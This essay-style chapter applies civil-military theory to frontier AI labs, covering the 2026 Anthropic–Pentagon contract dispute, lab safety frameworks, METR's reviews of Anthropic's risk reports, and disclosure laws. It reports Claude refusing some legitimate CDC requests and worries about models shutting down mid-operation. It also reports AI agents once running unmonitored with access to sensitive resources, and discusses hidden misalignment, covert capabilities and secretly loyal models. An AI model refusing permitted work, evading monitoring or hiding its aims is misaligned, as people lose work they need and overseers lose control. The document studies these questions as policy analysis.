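If models do the work, perhaps they can also refuse to do it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 on how the model should behave and why, notes that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed many people to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse to help with them, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

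OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it opposed AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". In October, it reorganized the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should normally treat instructions as the clearest guide to what people want, within firm limits set by OpenAI, and use judgment where instructions run out.

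The comparison with the two older models is loose but useful. OpenAI's model is a little like Huntington's officer, who follows lawful orders and leaves the larger purpose to others, except that a company holds the highest authority. Anthropic's constitution relies more on values the model is supposed to hold as its own, as Janowitz relied on officers' values and honor.

Experiments can partly show whether such values hold in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports on several kinds of training tried on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved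 the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

The last result recalls the West Point cadets, most of whom accepted a specific rule about social media, but many of whom had norms that gave way under partisan pressure. Teaching reasons seems to work better than drilling cases, at least for these models. But the test scenario was fictional, and nobody has tested whether a model would refuse a chief executive who was really trying to take power. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow settings.

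Even if an AI model's values held perfectly, they would differ from a human ethos because copies of the model share the same training. A thousand copies therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of refusal. If one copy can be talked into a scheme, most of the others probably can too, so in the calculation above they count as close to a single person.

The other difference is that a lab controls its model's values. A general can't change a colonel's conscience overnight, but a lab can retrain its model or use a version without safeguards. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that an earlier version of the Model Spec let anyone able to set its top-level rules point the system at any goal. The objection still applies to the October version, which leaves the firm limits to OpenAI. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse Anthropic, but Anthropic wrote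 the constitution and trains Claude.

Trained values could still do some of what an ethos does. They would stop a junior employee, a thief or a customer from using a model for a coup, and a leader who wanted the model's help would have to retrain it first. Retraining takes computing power and usually several people, and it leaves records. Forethought recommends checks at that stage: audits of models and their training data for hidden loyalties, security strong enough to stop the lab's own senior executives, and access for several independent parties. Each check needs people the chief executive can't dismiss.

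## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Forethought recommends checks to stop a lab's leaders from misusing their own models. In their dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic's leaders instead tried to stop the government from using a model in ways they thought dangerous. The dispute is the closest thing so far to a test of civilian control over a lab.

### A contract with two limits

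American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company. The fullest account of what happened next is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these limits. The Pentagon had accepted the limits without complaint and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they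 were in force.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

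Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that if used for surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he told Michael that the limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the military's expertise. He also made a different kind of argument, that existing law was not written to address the surveillance AI allows. That month he published a long essay calling for firm limits on what democracies do with AI, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times.

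### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

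Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had also offered to help move the military to another supplier.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and promised a transition to "a better and more patriotic service".

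The next business day, 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He added that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions and had become increasingly hostile in the press. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "we are very close here". *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

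### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the deadline. The wording it published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, a term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said the deal still ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. To enforce these limits, it relied on the laws and Pentagon policies cited in the contract, on keeping the models in the cloud under its own safeguards, and on involving its own security-cleared staff. After criticism, Sam Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement, and OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

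In April Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly stated that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. So all three companies recorded similar concerns, but only Anthropic insisted on terms that would bind the Pentagon beyond existing law.

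Many employees of the other labs sided with Anthropic. Before the deadline, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to hold to the same two limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had deserved more deliberation. In April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Thirty-eight people who worked at major AI companies told Lin's court that punishing Anthropic would chill professional debate about the technology.

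These employees defended a competitor even though this went against their own companies' commercial interests. That looks more like the conduct of a profession than the OpenAI revolt of 2023, when employees rallied around their own chief executive. But the letters did not stop either company from signing.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, which courts in different cities review, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

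| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sensitive military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
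| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond. The law she applied defines the risk as that of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system, and she saw no reason to expect sabotage from a vendor that openly insisted on contract terms. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that this risk applies to any AI vendor. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but objected to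 all the measures it had taken beyond that.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Katsas and Rao seem to have asked whether the military could depend on the product, whatever Anthropic intended, while Lin had asked whether Anthropic was likely to become a saboteur.

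Their question is reasonable for a buyer to ask. A model trained to avoid certain acts might refuse a legitimate request in an emergency, and tests can miss that. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. But a buyer who doubts a product normally stops buying it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive.

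On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former officials, including the former national security advisors Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They called the security rationale a pretext and warned that the ruling would threaten every defense contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

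At the start of December, Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its private dealings with defense contractors, while the Washington ruling kept Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had already reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models.

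### The case against a private veto

Hegseth's best argument, which does not depend on his claims about sabotage, is that voters can remove the people who write the laws on surveillance and war but not Anthropic's board. If a company may forbid uses that the law allows, it is making public policy without a mandate. Even if Anthropic's two limits sound attractive, the next supplier might refuse to support a particular ally, or a war its founders dislike. Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink in Crimea shows that a supplier can refuse during a battle. Wildeford's point that Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles also applies here. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, took the Washington ruling to confirm that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

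Michael gave the most troubling example for this argument. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic probably meant to offer flexibility, but such a call would involve a company executive in a military decision. With a fixed limit, a commander at least knows in advance what the tool will not be used for. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

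### The case for Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic knew more than its customer about how Claude fails. If a manufacturer believes that its product will kill the wrong people when used in a certain way, most of us would want it to say so and would not blame it for declining to sell the product for that use.

The law also has gaps where Anthropic set its limits, so a standard of "any lawful use" restricts the Pentagon less than it seems to. Federal agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. Before AI, the labor of combining such records gave people some protection. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and a secretary of defense can rewrite it.

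The Pentagon's spokesman had said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's supporters asked why it then needed the right to both. The former officials similarly wrote in October that the department had not explained why it should be able to conduct mass surveillance or how it could do so lawfully. The Pentagon can answer that a buyer may reject a restriction on principle, and that "mass surveillance" is vague enough for a cautious company to invoke it against ordinary intelligence work. These reasons would explain refusing Anthropic's terms, but not punishing the company for offering them.

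### Leaving it to Congress

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon. A statute would bind every supplier and every administration, and it would remain in force after a contract ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) laid out the issues for members of Congress in April.

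Legislation seems the best answer in principle, because it addresses both Hegseth's objection to unelected executives and Amodei's objection to outdated law, but Congress can be slow. It has argued for years about whether agencies should be allowed to buy Americans' data, and a 2024 bill to restrict this passed the House but never became law. Until Congress acts, the limits depend on the preference of whoever runs the executive branch if the standard is "any lawful use", or of one company if Anthropic's terms apply.

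Huntington's complaint that Congress draws officers into politics would apply to labs too, because those that want a statute have to lobby for it.

### A judgment about a tool or about policy?

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly on professional grounds and to surveillance mostly on policy grounds. The company told Reuters that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a claim that engineers can test, and better test results would probably have ended that refusal. It opposed surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, a problem that a more accurate model would make worse.

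Under Huntington's model, an officer could not refuse on either of Anthropic's grounds. A general who thinks a weapon is unreliable has a duty to say so, but deciding how many mistakes to accept in return for speed means deciding who bears the danger, and Huntington left such decisions to politicians. His exception for absurd orders covers only orders without political implications, and autonomous killing obviously has them. His exceptions for illegal and monstrous orders would not apply either, because the Pentagon had not ordered anyone to spy on Americans, but had only asked for a contract that did not forbid it.

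Anthropic also failed Huntington's test of neutrality. Amodei argued his case publicly during private negotiations. He told his staff that the administration disliked the company partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. A military officer who behaved like this would be campaigning. Lin treated the public statements as protected speech "on matters of public concern", which is surely right for a private company.

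### Direction or subjective control?

The contract term and the punishment should be judged separately. The term, "any lawful use", fits objective control fairly well because Hegseth applied it to every vendor, it left the limits to Congress and the courts, and its wording would be the same under a president from the other party. Replacing a supplier that refused the term was ordinary civilian direction.

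The punishment looks much more like subjective control, because Hegseth's complaint was partly about "Silicon Valley ideology" and he promised a more patriotic replacement. He also tried to cut Anthropic off from companies whose business with it had nothing to do with the military. The government's lawyers later backed away from this. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists their assurances to Lin's court, including that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

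Katsas and Rao rejected the charge of retaliation, so the judges disagree about motive. A better test would be a lab with politics friendlier to the administration that refused the same two uses. OpenAI can't be that test, because it accepted the term that Anthropic refused. With only one refusal to study, nobody can tell how much of the administration's response was due to Anthropic's contract terms and how much was due to its politics.

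### What Janowitz and Schiff would have noticed

Janowitz would have approved of engineers who asked what their model might do to civil liberties. He would have been less happy that Anthropic wrote the limits itself, without the involvement of a legislature or public body. He would also have blamed the civilians for not understanding what they were trying to control. Lin found that Michael's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works. Amodei could have corrected it if anyone had shown him the memo before Hegseth acted on it.

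The case also fits Janowitz's model poorly. By February 2026, Anthropic and the military had worked together for about two years, and Lin found that government customers had given the company only positive feedback about Claude's performance. That contact did not stop the relationship from collapsing within weeks. Perhaps the people who had worked together did not make the decisions.

Schiff's theory fits the breakdown, because the lab and the government disagreed about who could decide what a military model is for. It is less helpful for determining what counts as intervention. Hegseth was right about the veto if Anthropic was withholding its model to force a decision that belonged to the government, but if Anthropic was declining to sell something, it was not intervening at all. Its offer to help the Pentagon change suppliers supports the second reading. Public authority was also divided.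 The president, two courts and former officials of both parties took different positions, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief for Anthropic.

### A seller can decline

The comparison with officers is weakest on refusal, because a company may decline a contract while an officer may not decline a lawful order. Anthropic was also defending terms that the Pentagon had already accepted. The difference between officers and companies also arose in Lin's ruling. American courts let the government restrict the speech of its employees, and to some extent its contractors, more than that of other citizens. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott go far beyond what an employer or customer does. She added that Anthropic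 would have won even if the rule had applied.

A seller's refusal matters more when the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth said in February that he had many other vendors, and by the autumn the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work. Anthropic's "veto" therefore amounted to several months of expense and disruption. It would have been much stronger if Anthropic had been the only lab with a capable model, or if all the labs had refused together, as the employees who signed the open letter wanted.

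Using the Defense Production Act would have put Anthropic closest to an officer's position, because the company would have faced a legal command instead of an offer. Lawyers disagree about whether the government can use the act to force a company to supply a product without its usual restrictions. Hegseth threatened to use it but never did, so the dispute shows how Anthropic bargained with the state but not whether it would have obeyed an order.

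## How labs are overseen now, and which model each arrangement resembles

A supply contract like Anthropic's with the Pentagon covers little of what a lab does. Long before any sale, the lab decides which models to train, how to test them and which employees can use them. In the United States, labs still write most of their own rules for these decisions.

### Rules that labs write for themselves

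Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the lab will add if a model crosses one. The lab's own staff choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results. In Huntington's model, officers have similar freedom in technical matters, but the government grants it in exchange for obedience. Nobody granted it to the labs, which have it because they addressed the subject before lawmakers did.

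A lab can also change its framework. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized the change and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, since a lab that stops alone may just fall behind less careful rivals. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the lab can drop when keeping it would put the lab at a disadvantage.

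The evidence behind a lab's conclusions can be thin. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them.

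Anthropic's next risk report, in August, ran to 186 pages. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure, that AI agents had in one instance run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic was open about these failures, but its *Risk Report* (2026) also covers changes to two of the company's own thresholds and includes a section in which Claude reviews the misalignment assessment. The US Army was in a similar position after Vietnam, when it tested itself in exercises it had designed.

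### What METR found

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The case rested on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lacked strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it existed.

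The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

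The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing.

If METR is right, Anthropic reached a correct conclusion by a method that might not warn it when that conclusion stops being true. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but that protection disappears as models improve. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

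A reviewer can also agree with a lab about the danger but disagree about how the lab's rules apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a question that Anthropic itself decides.

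Outside criticism has some effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and found problems with the reasoning and with the sensitivity of the alignment tests. Anthropic had sent METR a revised version by 3 March. Huntington would have seen this as professional peer review, which can improve a group's standards but can't make it obey anyone.

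### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and called on other labs to do the same. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that METR had too few staff and close social ties to people at the labs, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. The point about authority seems right, because a bank supervisor works for a public agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't remove the supervisor.

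The terms Anthropic announced in October partly answered the objection. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), six METR staff got nearly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what such access can achieve. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR published its main conclusions freely. But its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. That concern is legitimate,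 but the redactions mean that readers must now trust METR's account instead of Anthropic's.

Lincoln's War Department sent Charles Dana to watch Grant, and Dana reported to people who could dismiss Grant. METR reports to the public, which cannot dismiss a lab's executives. If METR's staff learned that an executive was training a model to be secretly loyal to him, they could raise the alarm, and that might be enough to stop him. But they could not halt the training themselves, and the executive could try to end their access first.

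Self-regulation is a better check on a government, because a lab that controls its own models can refuse to help with something improper. Anthropic believed it was doing this when it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. But the public then depends on the conscience of executives whom nobody outside the lab can stop.

### What the law makes labs disclose

California and the European Union now require labs to disclose some of what they know, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. California's act, SB 53, also gives whistleblower protections to some lab staff.

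| Law | What the largest labs must disclose | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Their safety framework; a report with each new frontier model; serious incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries, for the state, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
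| The EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and enforcement powers from August 2026 | A public summary of training data; technical documents on request; for the most powerful models, serious incidents | Demand information, test a model, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |

The American laws let the labs set the thresholds. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped that rule in the version it agreed with the governor. California can punish a lab for breaking its published framework, which gives the lab a reason to publish a less demanding one. Calvin complained that Anthropic had done this by writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its voluntary policy and had no binding rules for models it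 uses internally, while Amodei again cited flexibility.

Disclosure of internal use matters most for guarding against a lab's own leaders, who could misuse a model without releasing it. California is unusual in asking about internal use, but the company writes the summaries, and the law is about catastrophes. An executive who used a model to collect compromising material on legislators might not cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

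The European Commission has the strongest power of the three because it can take a model off the market. It has no authority over a model that an American lab keeps for its own use, and it would not restrain a government either, because the Act exempts military and national-security uses.

Labs also try to shape the law. In 2026 Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that, according to Calvin, would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a lab's model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Legislators need technical advice, and Huntington expected officers to give it, but he would not have let them write the rules for their own supervision.

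### Executives in uniform and officials in labs

Janowitz wanted the people who held dangerous weapons to stay connected to the rest of society. The US Army created one of the most visible links between AI companies and the state on 13 June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. Their unit, Detachment 201, was to advise the Army on adopting commercial technology.

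The four took the officer's oath and may well have taught the Army something about software, but their commissions give the Army no authority over their companies. The unit therefore could not stop a chief executive from misusing a model. It could not stop a president either, because its members are junior to almost everyone who might give an improper order.

Detachment 201 also moves influence in the wrong direction for Janowitz's purposes. In frontier AI, the executives hold the dangerous technology, and the unit brings their outlook into the Army. The Army said it would keep them out of business involving their own companies. That is a sensible precaution, but an officer who advises the Army to buy more commercial AI still helps the whole industry, even if he never mentions his employer. Any outlook the executives absorb in return comes from a single large customer, the Army.

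Staff also move between labs and civilian agencies. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic the following year. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could hardly have tested frontier models without people who knew how labs build them. But an official who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to go easy on it. Almost everyone who moves comes from technology or national security, so these moves spread knowledge between two elites more than they bring in public values.

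### A trust and a foundation

Two labs have bodies meant to protect interests other than the shareholders'. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors and, under the original design, eventually a majority. They have chosen Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as directors. The trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

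Formally, this is a real check on Anthropic's leaders, because a board can dismiss a chief executive, but the trust has been quiet in practice. It can request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz. The trust may soon come under more pressure, because by late October Anthropic had filed to go public, and new shareholders will expect a return.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company's shares in the October 2025 restructuring. It can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated some of these terms before allowing the restructuring. This arrangement is closer to Janowitz's model than anything the labs have designed alone, because public officials helped set the standards. But nearly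 the same people, including Sam Altman, have served on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. And when the nonprofit's earlier board used its power to dismiss Altman, employees forced it to reverse the decision within days.

Neither body would help a company much against a government, because the trustees and directors can tell the company to refuse an official demand but add no legal power to its own. Google DeepMind has no equivalent body. It belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders control a majority of the shareholder votes.

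### Orders from the government

In June 2026, the American government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic obeyed it. This is the clearest case so far of the government giving a lab an order. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the directive could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

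So the government can stop a lab's leaders from distributing a model, at least for a while. The directive would have done little to prevent misuse by an American executive, who could have kept using the models in-house. Officials can also act only on problems they know about, and they reportedly learned of this one from Amazon Web Services. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" because most labs train and run their models on other firms' computers. Amazon could cut off a customer whose chief executive was planning to misuse its models, but Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, and Google owns the data centers its own lab uses.

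A government could abuse the same power. Officials gave Anthropic no specifics about the danger, and a president who wanted to punish a lab could also cite a secret threat. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A lab could still argue that an order violated the Constitution, but it would have fewer legal grounds than Anthropic had when it contested the Pentagon's designation.

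President Trump's executive order on frontier AI, also from June, was much less strict. It rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process in which labs can give the government access to a model for classified testing before release. Some AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects them to take part anyway. The process lets officials check a lab's claims independently. It also gives the executive branch early use of the strongest models. In early June, press reports described the National Security Agency using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Most legislators and voters will never see the test results, so the process does little to check the president.

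### Soft and full nationalization

"Soft nationalization" means leaving a lab in private hands while the state takes over more of its decisions. The Cairo Review describes three stages, in which the state first demands information, then requires permission for some releases, and then directs part of the lab's computing power and research. The state would formally take over the lab only after these measures had failed, or after a crisis. The essay argues that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. It also mentions Trump's interest in public stakes in leading labs, which has a precedent in the government's shareholding in the chipmaker Intel. A stake might give officials influence on the board. It would also give the Treasury a reason to want the lab's products to sell, so the state might come to share the lab's interests.

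Others have proposed or predicted a larger government role. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would end up running superintelligence development, and that a start-up's chief executive should not have such power. That November a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, but it would have funded companies instead of seizing them. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

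Huntington's model requires an official with the authority to give orders, which labs lack and nationalization would supply. Researchers could swear an oath, and the state could then leave technical work to them. A president could instead fill the lab with political allies, which would be a clear case of subjective control. Aschenbrenner trusted the constitutional checks that had restrained earlier presidents. These checks have relied partly on officials who refuse improper orders, and a state lab in which AI did most of the work would have fewer such officials. Nationalizing every lab would also remove the competitors that could expose or resist a government's misuse of AI.

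### Does control cost competence?

Huntington argued that giving an army autonomy would make it both skilled and obedient. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, assume the opposite. According to competence-control theory, a state that relies on outside experts wants both competence and control but can't maximize both. Experts with freedom and resources do better work but are harder to supervise, and strict supervision wastes some of their knowledge and speed. Governments are therefore never satisfied for long and keep changing the arrangement.

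Johansen and Kruck add two conditions that affect the choice. Fast technological change makes a state value private experts more, and strong rivalry with another power makes it value control more. They combine these conditions into four predictions and compare them with American policy on autonomous weapons.

| | Moderate technological change | Fast technological change |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate rivalry | The state and companies pool their efforts (1990s) | Loose rules and self-regulation (2000s to mid-2010s) |
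| Strong rivalry | The state builds its own capacity (mid to late 2010s) | Strict rules for companies (early 2020s) |

In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defense as China, AI was advancing slowly, and the Pentagon's research agency worked jointly with universities and firms. As AI sped up in the 2000s, the government left companies largely alone. This hurt the Army's Future Combat Systems program. The Army treated Boeing as a partner, had trouble overseeing it, and eventually canceled the program. By 2015 the United States was spending only 3.7 times as much as China, and the Pentagon tried to build up its own expertise but struggled to compete for talent. The Navy's plan for a combat drone became a plan for a refueling drone. In the early 2020s, as rivalry with China intensified and AI advanced quickly, the government bought more from companies and also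 regulated them more, for example by banning exports of AI chips to China.

Party politics explains this sequence less well. Rules stayed loose from George W. Bush's presidency into Obama's first term, and in-house building peaked under Trump, even though one might expect a Republican to prefer the market.

The classification is open to question, though. Johansen and Kruck call technological change in the mid to late 2010s moderate, partly because the number of AI patents leveled off. In those years a program beat one of the world's best Go players, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone counting breakthroughs instead of patents would have called the change fast, and the theory would then have predicted strict regulation several years too early. The failed programs are also weaker evidence than they seem, since the Pentagon has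 canceled many projects that had nothing to do with private expertise. All four periods also come from one country and one kind of weapon.

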